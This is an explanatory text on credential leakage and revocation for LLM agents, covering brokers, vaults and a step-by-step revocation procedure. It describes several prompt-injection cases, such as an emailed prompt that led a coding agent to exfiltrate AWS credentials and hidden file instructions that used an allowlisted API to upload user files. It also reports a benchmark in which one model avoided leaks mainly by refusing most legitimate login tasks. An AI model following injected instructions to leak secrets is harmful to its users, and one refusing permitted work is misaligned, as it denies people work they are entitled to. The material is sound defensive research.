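Alice's membrane could not take back Bob's link, key and tokens because they reached him as text. A language model receives only text, whereas an ordinary program also receives object references, which a membrane can revoke.

An AI agent consists of a model and a harness. The model takes in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and produces more of them. (Many models also accept images, but a picture of an API key is as easy to copy as the key.) The harness is ordinary software that sends text to the model, reads the reply and carries out any action it requests, such as fetching a web page.

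Suppose Bob is an agent of this kind, and Alice gives his harness the project object through a membrane. The harness can hold the reference but the model can't, so to see the customer list, the model writes a request such as `read project/customers`. The harness matches the name to the wrapped project, calls it and adds the list to the model's text. Anything the model uses therefore has to appear in its text as a name or a secret.

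Revocation works when the model has only a name. Only the harness can use `project/customers` to reach anything, and its call fails after Alice turns the switch off. A KeyKOS program that asks for "slot 5" works in much the same way, so dealing in text isn't a weakness in itself. An API key, however, still works after Alice turns the switch off, so a model that has been given the key itself can keep using it. Giving the model the key is usually quicker than building something to hold it on the model's behalf.

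### Keys and documents in the same text

The text a model receives for one reply is its context. Bob's context might contain the developer's instructions, Alice's request, the customer list, the output of a script and an API key, all in a single sequence. Labels may show which part came from Alice and which from a file, but the labels are tokens too, and no kernel enforces them. A context therefore provides the one thing Boebert's attack needed, a place where access and data can mix.

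The model can also change the form of what it has read. Suppose Alice's company scans outgoing messages for the key `k7Qp2`, which is much shorter than a real one. The scanner will miss the key if it is reversed, as `2pQ7k`, or spelled out, as "small k, seven, capital Q, small p, two", although a reader could recover it from either. To catch every version, the scanner would have to recognise every way of writing those five characters.

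A model doing honest work has little reason to disguise a key, but anything in its context can influence what it does next, and some of that text may come from strangers. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the agent will read, such as an instruction to post its API key to a certain address. The model may follow these instructions as if they had come from Alice.

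*CredLeakBench* (2026) tests whether agents send login details only to destinations entitled to them. Every model tested leaked some, both when a user had asked the agent to log in and when nobody had. Claude Opus 4.8's leak rate was 31.2% with a login request and 1.8% without one. However, its rate of false refusals rose from 6.6% to 88.3% without the request, so it avoided leaks largely by refusing legitimate work. Nearly every model leaked most when the connection was unencrypted, which should have been a warning. Later models may do better, but an owner planning a revocation shouldn't assume that an agent has kept a key secret.

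### The five-stage chain

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, divide the exposure of a key into five stages. With Bob as the agent, the stages might go like this:

1. **Introduction.** At 09:20 Alice pastes an API key into the chat so that Bob can fetch the sales figures. The key could also have come from a source file or a tool's settings.
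2. **Propagation.** The systems around the model copy the key into the conversation history, logs, a memory store, code that Bob writes and error messages.
3. **Trigger.** A hostile document, a malicious tool or an ordinary mistake by the model causes the key to come out.
4. **Execution.** Whoever has the key uses it, and the service allows everything the key allows.
5. **Persistence.** The key goes on working outside the agent, the session and the company where it started.

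The second stage can produce more copies of the key than people expect. Many harnesses resend the whole conversation at every step, because the model retains nothing between requests. If Bob takes 40 steps after Alice pastes the key, the harness sends the key to the model's provider 40 times, and any of those requests may leave a log entry. Bob might also write a script containing the key and pass it to a second agent that draws the charts, whose own context and history would then contain the key too. Alice sees only one message on her screen, and deleting it may not delete any of the other copies.

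For the third stage, Kenney and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark of ten defences against prompt injection, none of which proved robust. For the fifth, they cite a 2019 study that found many secrets in public code remained valid long after being published.

Kenney and colleagues work for Corvic AI, which makes a credential vault, and they use the chain to argue for the vault before reporting an experiment on it. This gives them a reason to emphasise the first two stages, which a vault can prevent. They acknowledge that an agent without any secret could still misuse an operation it has permission to perform. A more important limitation is that the chain shows what can happen but not how often. They call pasting keys into a chat common but don't count how many people do it or how many pasted keys are stolen.

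If Alice gave Bob a key of his own, she can still disable every copy by voiding the key at the issuer. But she has to know that the key was in the conversation, and until she voids it, a thief can use any copy.

### Leaks in agent skills

*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements of the second stage. A skill is a package that teaches an agent a task, such as posting to a social network. It contains written instructions, which the harness adds to the model's context, and usually some scripts for the harness to run. Many frameworks run these scripts directly on the user's computer with ambient authority, so the scripts can read settings files and stored passwords without requesting permission.

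The researchers started with SkillsMP, a large marketplace for skills, and narrowed the field in steps.

| Step | Skills remaining |
|---|---|
| Everything on the marketplace on 12 February 2026 | 170,226 |
| Random sample | 17,022 |
| Contains words or patterns associated with credentials | 8,679 |
| The instructions or code appear to handle credentials unsafely | 3,156 |
| Behaves suspiciously in a sandbox | 1,427 |
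| Three reviewers agree that it leaks credentials | 520 |

For the sandbox tests, they ran each skill with a Claude Code agent in an isolated container. They supplied fake credentials, each with a marker unique to that skill, and looked for the markers in network traffic, files and the program's output. They ran each skill three times with ordinary content and three times with content that included hostile instructions, such as a web page telling the agent to output the API key. A skill went to the reviewers if it showed signs of a leak in at least two ordinary runs or one hostile run. The reviewers cleared 907 skills that sent credentials only where their documentation said they would and where the task required it.

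The reviewers judged 437 of the remaining 520 skills careless and 83 malicious. Together, the skills had 1,708 security issues, 1,371 of them in the careless group. Of those 1,371 issues, 1,007 involved printing or logging sensitive information, and 249 were credentials written directly into the skill's files. A further 110 involved unsafe ways of passing credentials, such as on a command line, and 5 were credentials left behind in places such as temporary files.

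Printing tokens is so common because it used to be fairly safe. A developer checking whether a login works adds a line that prints the token, sees it on the screen and forgets to remove the line. An agent framework captures the same output and puts it in the model's context. One skill for Google Workspace printed both its access token and its refresh token, though the model didn't need to see either, so anyone who could talk to the agent might obtain them by asking it to show that output.

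Chen and colleagues judged 466 of the 520 skills exploitable "during normal execution". That phrase must include encounters with hostile content, because 237 of the 520 met the sandbox threshold only in the hostile runs. The other 283 showed signs of leaking in at least two of the three ordinary runs. The 54 skills not judged exploitable contained hard-coded credentials but leaked nothing while running. It isn't clear how they passed the sandbox stage, which was meant to keep only skills that behaved suspiciously at run time.

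After the researchers disclosed the problems, the owners of 107 repositories removed credentials from their code. The same credentials remained in more than 50 forks, independent copies that don't pick up later deletions from the original repository. Those credentials could still work unless the owners also voided them at the issuer. Chen and colleagues describe the credentials in the forks as active but don't report checking whether the services still accepted them.

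The study's methods would miss some leaks. It excluded 8,343 skills because they contained none of the chosen keywords. The code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript, and it stopped tracking a key if the program copied it to a second variable. Some harmful code may also have stayed dormant during the short sandbox runs.

The results are harder to apply to agents in use because they come from one marketplace and describe skill files, not live deployments. The 520 skills are 3.1% of the sample, but a skill that nobody has installed counts as much as one with thousands of users. The study therefore shows that many published skills have a route from a script's output to a model's context, but Alice can't use it to estimate the chance that her own agent has leaked a key.

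### Context, saved memory and weights

People sometimes ask whether an agent can forget a secret, and the answer depends on where the secret is.

| Where the secret is | How it got there | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The harness included it in the model's text | End the session and delete the stored conversation |
| Saved memory | The harness saved a note or summary for later sessions | Find and delete the entry and anything derived from it |
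| Weights | Somebody trained a model on text that contained it | Retrain without it, or try to alter the weights |

Context is the simplest of these. When a session ends, the model no longer has the text unless the harness supplies it again. The provider may still keep the conversation or its logs for some time.

Saved memory can restore information that Alice removed by ending Bob's session, even if no one intends it. Suppose Bob's harness saved a note at 10:30 that read "sales figures need key" followed by the key. Alice ends the session at noon and starts a fresh one on Friday. The harness selects the note as relevant and adds it to the new context, so Bob has the key again. If Alice had voided the key, the note would do no harm. But no issuer can void the fact that a customer's contract ends in March, so she has to find and delete any note that contains it. A search for the original wording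 may miss the note if the harness saved a summary.

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its replies. Using a model doesn't normally change them, so Bob's session affects the weights only if somebody later trains a model on the transcript. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026) warns that this can happen when platforms or agents collect and reuse private code, prompts or records of an agent's actions. Its recent example is a user's unproven allegation that a coding tool had uploaded entire project histories, which can retain deleted credentials.

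Training makes a model better at predicting each token from the ones before it, whether the text is an API key or anything else. A model is more likely to memorise a random key if it recurs in many files or appears next to distinctive text, such as the service's web address. The chance that the model reproduces the whole key is the product of its chances of getting each token right. If the key has 20 tokens and the model gives the correct one a 90% chance each time, the chance of reproducing the key is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Someone who knows the text before the key would need about eight attempts on average, so the key's randomness no longer protects it.

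Unlearning is the removal of training data from a finished model. *Scrub It Out!* (2025), which applies it to models that write code, distinguishes exact unlearning, which aims to remove the data's influence completely, from approximate unlearning, which adjusts the weights to resemble those of a model that never saw the data. Many earlier methods erased whole passages, so removing a key would also have damaged the model's knowledge of the surrounding code. An alternative is to erase only the tokens to which the model assigns low probability, but in code this tends to pick out unusual variable names and miss keys with a predictable format. *Scrub It Out!* instead uses a secret-scanning program to find the keys and targets them.

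Unlearning may not remove all of the data. *TRACE* (2026) presents attacks that reconstruct text after approximate unlearning, and it cites a 2025 paper by Wu, Pang and colleagues on extracting data after exact unlearning. Unlearning doesn't change existing copies of the model, so an attacker who kept the old version can start from that. Alice can still void a key, but she could better protect the customer list by preventing the provider from training on her transcripts.

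### Whether ordinary programs are any different

Ordinary web programs also pass credentials as strings. When a customer pays, an online shop's program might read its key for the payment service from a settings file and add it to a request. That key is as easy to copy as Bob's.

But the shop's programmer decided in advance where the key goes. A reviewer can find every line of code that uses it, and it takes the same route for every customer. Customers normally can't redirect it by typing instructions into the address field. Attackers sometimes can, but only by exploiting a bug, which the programmer can fix.

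An agent's model chooses its actions as it works, based on the text in its context. This undermines Miller's tighter estimate of authority, which relies on reading the code of a few programs. Alice can learn from the harness code which actions the model can request, but not which ones it will request after reading a particular email. She therefore has to use the crude estimate, in which any key the model has read may go anywhere the agent can send text.

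Other evidence counts against a strong version of the claim. Programs printed secrets into logs long before agents existed. Kenney and colleagues report that GitGuardian, a company that sells secret-scanning software, found at least one secret in 4.61% of the 69.6 million public GitHub repositories it scanned. In Chen and colleagues' sample, 107 skills, or about 0.6%, had hard-coded credentials. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since a repository can be much larger than a skill and the scanners used different rules. Still, they give no reason to think that people who write skills are unusually careless. None of these studies measured leaks from agents and ordinary programs in the same way, so the case that agents are affected most rests on how agents choose paths.

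The problem also depends on the agent's design. If the harness holds the key and the model receives only a name for it, ordinary code again controls where the key goes, as in the online shop. This doesn't work for information the model needs to do its job. An agent that has to comment on individual customers must read about them, and what it reads goes into its context.

### What a standards group chose

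In 2026, a group at the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which develops identity standards, considered whether agent systems should use references and mostly decided against them, even though references are much easier to revoke than strings. Karp was comparing capability systems for this group.

Karp told the mailing list in March that the group had decided to use capabilities and wanted a specification for passing permissions to, by and between agents on different machines, for any kind of resource. That scope excluded capabilities that depend on special hardware or an operating system, purely local object references, and systems for a single type of resource, such as Tahoe-LAFS. Karp did not suggest that local references were unsafe. The group was still considering E's references, which work across a network.

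Karp also said caretakers would always work, though he was concerned about their cost, speed and resilience. They are harder to use with agents. Somebody has to set up a caretaker before lending access, but an agent plans as it goes, so nobody knows in advance which caretakers it will need. Karp added that an agent might be able to write them itself. A membrane avoids part of this difficulty by creating its wrappers automatically.

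By April, according to Zagidulin (2026), the group had found that basically only two of the systems it had evaluated, zcaps and UCANs, let a holder pass on a permission that someone else had passed to it. Both use certificates.

*Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, the group's early draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, raises a problem with the choice to work across machines. It states that all forms of capability depend on secrets, such as tokens or signing keys, and that nobody knows whether agents can keep secrets. This is true of the certificates and tokens on the group's list, but not of the local references the group had set aside, since a KeyKOS capability stays safe even if an attacker reads its bits.

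Bucci and colleagues also expect agents to share credentials more readily than people do, because the threat of punishment is unlikely to deter an agent. They don't test this prediction. They think a rule against passing on access wouldn't help much, because a holder can share its secret or relay requests. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* also advises against unconditional bans, because people work around them.

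*Delegated Authority Evaluations* (Zagidulin and Caballero, 2026), a later document from the group, is firmer. The working group has agreed on the text, but the foundation's steering committee has yet to approve it. The document says agents can't be trusted to keep secrets, since a clever prompt may extract them. It calls certificates the only viable backbone for passing authority between agents, and bearer tokens dangerous in any part of such a system because they tend to turn up in logs and context windows. It also describes people who paste their own OAuth token into an agent's prompt. The service then can't tell the agent from the person, and nobody can revoke the agent's access without revoking the person's too.

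Certificates can give each agent separate access, but they don't restore what a membrane provides. According to UCAN's documentation, its certificates don't offer confinement. Zagidulin and Caballero found that revocation depends on a network connection in every system they surveyed. None of the systems specifies what should happen if the connection fails.

Because agents can leak signing keys, one proposal is to keep the keys outside the agent, in a more predictable component that signs requests on its behalf.

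## Keeping credentials out of an agent's text

A broker is a component that holds a credential and adds it to the agent's requests, so the agent never sees it. Bob's model then needs only a handle, which is a name or number that works inside one session because a trusted table in that session links it to the real capability or credential. If Bob's context contains the handle `sales-api` instead of the key, someone who later finds that text in a log can't use it to log in to anything.

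Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 exercise that shows the risk of leaving a credential where an agent can read it. A researcher at the company emailed a colleague a prompt to paste into Claude Code, its coding agent. The prompt contained ordinary set-up steps, along with instructions to read the user's AWS credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. Claude did this in 24 of 25 attempts. The model's safeguards had nothing unusual to detect because the instructions came from the user. The attack would have failed if the agent had been unable to reach the credentials file.

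### Handles and how they go wrong

The numbers Unix programs use for open files are handles, because each works only through a table the kernel keeps for that program. An agent's harness can keep a table too. Alice's might link `sales-api` to a key and `customers` to the wrapped project object from her membrane, so the model uses the same kind of name for both.

Identifying a resource by a bare number is risky because the number can be reused. An example from CHERIoT, a platform for small devices whose processors guard against forged pointers, involves Unix files. When a program closes file 3 and opens another, the kernel may give the new file the same number. Any part of the program that still uses the old number will then read or overwrite the wrong file, even with no attacker involved. An agent could make the same mistake if its harness numbered its connectors (the table's entries for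 outside services). Suppose Bob saves a note to clear out connector 3, the test database. If the harness then restarts and gives that number to the live database, he may empty the live database instead.

CHERIoT replaces the number with a sealed capability, which is a kind of pointer. Any code can pass it along, but only a component with the right to unseal it can use it. Closing a connection invalidates every pointer to it. A language model can't hold a pointer, so the harness has to approximate this with text. It can generate long random handles, never issue the same one twice, and reject any handle missing from its table. Using the handle in Bob's old note would then produce an error.

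Bob could still choose a valid handle for the wrong thing, by mistake or because he followed an instruction in a document. Alice can limit this by putting only the connectors the job needs in the table. If the table has no entry for payroll, Bob can't get the harness to open it, whatever he reads.

### One request through a broker

Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, describe a prototype broker for web requests and for commands sent to other machines over SSH, a remote-login protocol. If Bob used it to fetch Alice's sales figures, the request would go like this:

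1. Bob's harness opens a session. The broker asks the operating system which process is calling, so the process can't pretend to be another one.
2. The harness asks to use `SALES_API_KEY` and states the host, the path and the type of request. The broker checks Alice's policy, which may require a person's approval, and issues a handle.
3. The harness sends the handle with the details of the request, a sequence number, a one-time random value and the time.
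4. The broker checks that the session is active, that the handle hasn't expired, that nobody has revoked it, that the message isn't a repeat, and that Bob hasn't used up his allowance of calls.
5. The broker compares the destination and the contents with what the handle permits. It refuses the request if Bob has supplied a login header of his own.
6. The broker adds the key, sends the request, removes any credentials from the reply and passes the rest to Bob. It also records the request in a log.

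The broker removes credentials from the reply because some services repeat the request's headers in it, which would put the key in Bob's context. The broker can easily find an exact copy of a key it holds, but it has more trouble recognising a key that the service has encoded or a token it has never seen.

If Alice revokes the handle at noon, Bob's next request fails at step 4. She doesn't need to hunt for copies of the key, because Bob never had it, and a copy of the handle won't work outside his session. As with Ted and the wrapped folder, everyone who depended on Bob's access loses it when he does. But revoking the handle doesn't void the key at the issuer, so if Alice had pasted the key into a chat last week, that copy would still work.

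### What tests have found

Kenney and colleagues tested their company's vault on 27 September 2026. They ran code inside its sandbox in two experiments, one with a connector that let the code use a GitHub account and one with a connector for FRED, a database of economic statistics. They wrote down the expected result of each of their 16 probes before running it.

| What the code tried | What happened |
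|---|---|
| Requesting the GitHub account's details without supplying a key | It succeeded, so the vault must have added the key |
| Looking for credentials in 20 environment variables, 12 common file locations and its own prepared request | It found none |
| Calling three services that repeat back the headers they receive | No key appeared in the replies |
| Calling OpenAI's API, for which it had no connector | OpenAI refused the request because it had no credentials |
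| Asking two cloud platforms' internal addresses for credentials | Neither replied within six seconds |

The GitHub request was the positive control. Without it, a sandbox with no network connection could have passed many of the same tests. The echo services and OpenAI's API were negative controls, which showed that the vault didn't attach the key to every request. All 16 security results were as expected.

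The FRED connector didn't work because its settings put the key in a header, but FRED requires it in the web address. FRED returned a missing-key error. Kenney and colleagues scored whether a connector worked separately from security, so that a failure like this wouldn't count as either a security pass or a security failure. Still, the absence of leaks is weaker evidence in the FRED run than in the GitHub run, because nothing in the FRED run shows the vault using the key successfully.

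The researchers chose the 16 probes themselves and acknowledge that these can't be used to estimate how often a leak would occur. They didn't test redirects, which are replies that direct a program to repeat its request at another address. If GitHub's server redirected a request to an attacker's site and the broker sent the key along, the attacker would have it. They also didn't test what happens when an approved service is hostile. Most importantly for Alice, none of the probes disabled a connector and then tried it again, so the results don't show how quickly the vault cuts off access.

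Jin and colleagues also compared their own system, CapSeal, with two set-ups that gave the agent its credentials directly. They used scripted prompts that asked for the key. Both set-ups exposed the key in every web trial, while CapSeal never did, as one would expect, since its agent doesn't have the key. No system leaked anything in the SSH trials.

They also tested whether an agent could use a credential outside its permitted purpose. No agent did this in any system, even the two without a broker, so the test can't show that the broker prevents misuse. Their confidence interval, 0 to 3.7%, is what 100 trials without a failure would give. The broker added about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request on the same machine, which is unlikely to matter when the service is on the internet.

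Pluto Security did one of two outside reviews of Anthropic's hosted agents. In about April 2026, it ran agents in the sandbox and tried several ways around the sandbox's network controls, all of which failed. It confirmed that an agent could read ordinary environment variables, attached files and its own instructions. It also reports that credentials in Anthropic's vault never enter the sandbox, but doesn't describe how it tested this, so the claim has less support than the network findings.

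The other review, hi120ki's *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, concludes that code in the sandbox can't get at credentials. It also says the service embeds repository tokens in the settings of the local copy of the code. Git, which manages that copy, normally keeps those settings in a plain text file. Anyone relying on the conclusion would do well to check that file for tokens.

### Brokers that companies offer

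Brokers aren't yet standard. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, finds that many agent frameworks still tell developers to keep API keys in unencrypted environment variables. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment where an audit found keys in start-up scripts and in settings files that any user of the machine could read. The remedy was to run a broker beside each agent, so that the agent's own container held no keys.

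AI companies now offer their own brokers. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes a sandbox with an environment variable that contains a meaningless placeholder. When a request leaves for an approved host, a proxy replaces the placeholder with the real secret. OpenAI has a similar system, in which printing the variable shows only the placeholder. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a proxy on the user's computer that writes the login header for each request.

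Alice also needs a way to give the broker her key without pasting it into the chat. OpenClaw's *Secrets* describes a tool that lets an agent request a credential by name. The user types the credential into a separate prompt, and the agent receives only a reference to it.

Anthropic lets an owner restrict the proxy to replacing placeholders in a request's headers, because an agent often builds the body from whatever text it is working with. If a hidden instruction tells Bob to post his placeholder as a public comment on an approved site, a proxy that also replaces placeholders in the body will publish the real key.

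Replacing a placeholder doesn't work for every program. Some services, including Amazon's, require a program to sign requests with the secret, and a signature calculated from the placeholder is wrong. OpenAI advises owners to keep such a secret in their own application and give the agent a tool that performs the whole operation. Anthropic's proxy changes only outgoing traffic, so if a program exchanges the stored secret for a session token, the token arrives in the sandbox as ordinary text. Anthropic advises owners to make that exchange themselves and store the token in the vault.

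OpenAI's *Shell*, the guide to a tool that lets models run commands, doesn't say whether the tool's broker removes credentials from replies. In the guide's example, the broker sends a test key to httpbin, a service that repeats back the headers it receives, and the model reports what it sees. Alice could find out by running this example with a worthless key.

Brokers can be awkward to install. Most web traffic is encrypted, so a proxy has to decrypt each request, add the credential, and encrypt the request again. According to a guide from Anthropic, the owner must install a certificate that makes the agent's programs trust the proxy. Some programs also ignore the usual proxy settings, so the owner has to redirect their traffic at the network level. A custom tool that makes the request from outside the sandbox avoids the decryption, but somebody has to write one for each service.

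An agent that uses a broker may still have other credentials. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code in the sandbox can read the key that connects the sandbox to OpenAI, although that key permits nothing else. NVIDIA advertises a system that keeps the model provider's key out of the agent's reach. In the same description, NVIDIA says the system also puts service-specific variables into the sandbox but does not make clear whether they contain real keys.

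Services also differ in what happens when an owner removes or replaces a secret. The table includes two other products, one from Infisical, which sells software for managing secrets, and one from E2B, which hosts sandboxes for agents.

| Service | What the owner does | Effect on an agent that is already running |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Deletes or archives a credential | Takes effect without a restart, the next time the service checks its credentials |
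| OpenAI | Deletes a credential | The session keeps running, and the token remains valid at the provider |
| OpenAI | Replaces a sandbox secret | The existing sandbox doesn't receive the replacement |
| Infisical | Replaces a secret | The proxy uses the new one within a minute |
| E2B | Deletes a secret | The proxy still sends requests, but without the header that contained it |

Anthropic doesn't say how often it checks. It says running sessions continue after an owner archives a whole vault, even though archiving erases the secrets in it, so Alice can't infer from a running session that the credential still works. With OpenAI, she should assume an existing sandbox can use the old secret until she ends the session or voids the secret at the issuer. With E2B, a request for a public page will succeed even after she deletes the secret, because that page never needed it.

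### Short-lived and key-bound tokens

If Bob has to hold a token, Alice can give him one that expires soon. This gives a thief less time to use it, but the token needs frequent renewal. Bob can still misuse it until it expires, and he mustn't be able to renew it himself. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) combines short lifetimes with a broker. Whenever one agent passes work to another, the broker issues a new token, tied to the receiving agent, with the same or narrower permissions. The broker is about 160 lines of code. In its developers' own test, it blocked four attacks that succeeded without it, including token theft and an attempt to gain extra permissions.

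A system can also tie a token to a secret key, so that the token alone is useless. Two OAuth standards do this. RFC 8705, from 2020, ties the token to the certificate a program uses to open its encrypted connection. RFC 9449, from 2023, has the program sign a short statement for each request. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that the statement covers the type of request, the address, the time and a one-time value, so a thief who captures one can't reuse it for a different request.

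As with certificates, this protects against leaks into logs, but if Bob can copy both the key and the token, he can still share them. *AI Identity* adds that an operator can duplicate an agent's whole container, and that the copies can't be told apart cryptographically. If the key is a file in that container, every copy includes it.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keeping the key in hardware, which would prevent copying. It also proposes having a person sign statements that limit what the agent may do, and requiring approval for individual actions. The scheme requires special hardware and services that accept it. Even then, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out, proving possession of a key doesn't show that the model chose an action for an authorised purpose. If a hostile document persuades Bob to delete a record, he can send a validly signed request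 to delete it.

### Lock words and separate tokens for tools

*A Password-Capability System* (Anderson, Pose and Wallace, 1986) describes another way to make copied text useless. Capabilities in this system were strings of bits containing a password, so programs could copy them freely. A program's owner could confine it by giving it a lock word, a secret number that the operating system combined with the passwords the program presented.

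As a simplified example, suppose the real password is 9 and Bob's lock word is 5. In binary these are 1001 and 0101. Alice flips the bits of 9 wherever 5 has a 1, which gives 1100, or 12, and gives that to Bob. When Bob presents 12, the operating system flips the same bits and gets 9 again. If Bob sends 12 to Ted, whose program has a different lock word or none, the system refuses it when Ted presents it. If someone smuggles the real password to Bob, it fails too, because the system turns 9 into 12.

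Lock words need an operating system that handles every use of a capability. They can't protect an ordinary API key, which a web service accepts from anyone who sends it. They also don't stop Bob from relaying requests for Ted. A broker's session-bound handle does much the same job for web services, because every use of the handle goes through the broker, just as every use of a capability goes through the operating system.

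The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, addresses a different way tokens can spread. A tool server may need to call another service, and its programmer might forward the token the agent sent. The protocol's 2025 specification forbids this. A server must accept only tokens issued for it, and must get a separate token for any service it calls.

This keeps a token leaked from one tool from working elsewhere, and lets Alice revoke each connection separately, but each server adds a login and a token to look after. The rule doesn't stop a server from using its own token on Bob's behalf, as the accounting program did, so Alice has to make sure the server checks what Bob may ask for.

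### Tracking where data goes

A broker can keep an API key from Bob, but not a customer list he has to read. Some researchers instead track data as the agent uses it and block it from going to the wrong place. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), does this with two models. One sees Alice's request but no untrusted documents, and writes a short program to carry out the request. The other extracts information from the documents but can't use tools.

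CaMeL runs the program in an interpreter that tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and checks this information against a policy before each action. If Alice asks Bob to email the report to Dave, an instruction hidden in a customer record can't add another recipient to the program, because the model that wrote the program never read the record. But if Dave's address came from an untrusted document, an attacker could have changed it. The policy could then block the email or require Alice to confirm it.

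FIDES, from Microsoft researchers in the same year, also labels data by secrecy and trustworthiness. It can store untrusted text in a variable so that the model can plan without reading it.

Somebody has to write the policies for this kind of tracking, and strict policies can block legitimate tasks. In a revised version of the CaMeL paper, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that face prompt injections, compared with 84% for an agent without the protection.

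The CaMeL paper also describes side channels. A program might fetch a web page once for each unit of a private number, so whoever runs the page could learn the number by counting visits, even though no request contains it. An error can also reveal a fact if the program stops only when that fact is true. Stricter rules about repeated and conditional steps reduce such leaks but block more legitimate programs. CaMeL can't track data after it leaves the interpreter for an outside service.

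### Misuse through a working broker

The main objection to brokers is that Bob doesn't need to see a key to do damage with it. If his connector can delete customer records, a hostile document may lead him to delete them, and the broker will add the key to a request that looks normal. Kenney and colleagues accept this. They gave each of eight threats a risk score out of 25, and their vault lowers the score for a connector with too much power only from 20 to 15. The scores are their own judgements, but the small reduction makes sense, because hiding a key doesn't change which actions the service allows with it.

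Restricting the destination isn't enough by itself. Anthropic describes an attack on its desktop agent, which could contact only a short list of approved addresses, including Anthropic's API. Hidden instructions in a file gave the agent an attacker's API key, which it used to upload the user's files to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because the API was on the list. Anthropic now thinks of each approved address as giving the agent access to every function there. Its fix was a proxy that accepts only the session's own token. CapSeal similarly refuses login headers supplied by the agent.

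Alice therefore has to restrict which data Bob can request as well as where he can send it. For a sales report, the broker might allow him to read totals and refuse everything else. If he needs individual customer records, she could limit how many he can fetch per hour. Suppose the project has 10,000 customer records and each request returns 50. Without a limit, Bob could copy all of them in 200 requests. With a limit of 20 requests an hour, he could read at most 3,000 between 09:00 and 12:00, but a report that covers every customer would take ten hours.

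She could also approve important actions herself. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of requests for permission and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. Most requests may have been harmless, so we can't tell from that figure how many bad ones got through. But the finding suggests that she should save her approval for a few actions, such as deleting records or making payments.

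Requests that create new access can undo the benefit of having a broker. If the sales service lets its users create API keys, Bob could ask for one through the broker at 11:00. The reply would contain a key that the broker has never seen and may not recognise as a secret. After Alice revokes his handle at noon, Bob could still use that key directly with the service. He might create a sharing link, a webhook or a user account in the same way. Alice should have the broker refuse all such requests, or give it a credential without permission to create new access.

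## Carrying out a revocation and checking that it worked

Alice can make the noon revocation much easier by starting a record at 09:00 of every string that Bob receives or creates. For each one she notes the issuer, the expiry time, how to void it, which other programs use it, and whether it can create further credentials. The membrane can log text that passes through it, even though it doesn't wrap that text. It can't log anything Bob got over a connection outside the membrane, so she should also compare her record with each service's own lists of keys, links and webhooks.

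The record shouldn't contain the full strings, since anyone who read it would have Bob's access. The issuer's ID for a key is usually enough to identify it. In *Keys on Doormats*, a study of credentials exposed on public websites, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) used only the first 15 characters of each credential to find it in older copies of the same pages. Alice will need the full strings for testing, so she should keep them in a locked store until then.

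### The steps in order

1. Stop Bob's program. While it is running, it can renew tokens and make new links as fast as Alice cancels the old ones. She should end it from outside instead of asking it to shut down, and keep its files and conversation history, which may contain strings missing from her record.
2. Turn off the membrane. This disables every wrapped reference, including any that Bob passed on.
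3. Void the credentials that can create others, and then the ones they created. This comes before closing Bob's own connections because it also cuts off anyone who has a copy.
4. Close the paths that the membrane never wrapped, such as Bob's network access and any helper that acts on his messages.
5. Remove standing effects. If Alice deleted the webhook while a path to the service was still open, somebody could register it again.
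6. Delete stored copies of the strings and the data. They come last because a copy may be the only evidence of which key to void.

If a supplier runs Bob on its own servers, Alice may have to start at step 2 and ask the supplier to stop him. Leaving an intruder's program running is risky. According to Google Cloud's guidance on compromised credentials, an attacker who still controls a developer's computer may copy the new tokens as soon as the developer logs in again.

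Alice should look for new credentials again after step 3 has taken full effect, because someone holding a cancelled key can use it to create others until it stops working. Eduard Agavriloae, a security researcher, found that a deleted AWS key worked for another four seconds, long enough to create new credentials. Google Cloud tells administrators to search their logs for keys and user accounts created during an incident.

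Some tokens cannot be voided individually. On Google Cloud, access tokens for a service account, which is an account used by a program, can keep working after an administrator deletes the key used to obtain them. They last up to 60 minutes by default, or up to 12 hours if the owner has allowed it. The guidance is to disable the whole account or deny its permissions, then wait for the longest token lifetime to pass before restoring access. If Alice re-enabled the account after 20 minutes, a 60-minute token issued just before she disabled it would work for another 40 minutes.

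### When other programs need the same credential

If Bob and the accounting program share a key, Alice has to decide whether to create the replacement before or after she revokes the old key. Google Cloud's general advice is to create the new credential, give it to every program that needs it, and then revoke the old one. For a break-in, Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* recommends revoking everything at once and only then issuing replacements.

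Docker drew this lesson from an attack on Trivy, a free security scanner made by Aqua Security. In late February 2026, attackers stole a powerful access token from the project. The Trivy team replaced its credentials after disclosing the theft on 1 March, but didn't revoke all the old ones at the same time. NVD's *CVE-2026-33634 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, says that the replacement took a few days and that the attackers could have used a still-valid token to steal the new secrets. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) says only that the attackers kept some access through still-valid credentials.

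On 19 March the attacker published a malicious version of Trivy and redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of a related tool to code that stole its users' credentials. The team contained this about three hours after it began. Three days later the attacker returned, published more malicious copies and made some of Aqua's internal code public.

The right order depends on whether the party losing access could read the replacement. If Bob's old key opens the folder where Alice would save the new one, she should follow Docker's advice and accept an outage. If he can't reach the accounting program's settings, Google's order avoids the outage but leaves Bob with access for a few more minutes. Google also suggests disabling the old key before deleting it, to check that the new one works. If the accounting program fails, Alice can turn the old key back on while she fixes the problem.

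### Why deleting a copy doesn't void the string

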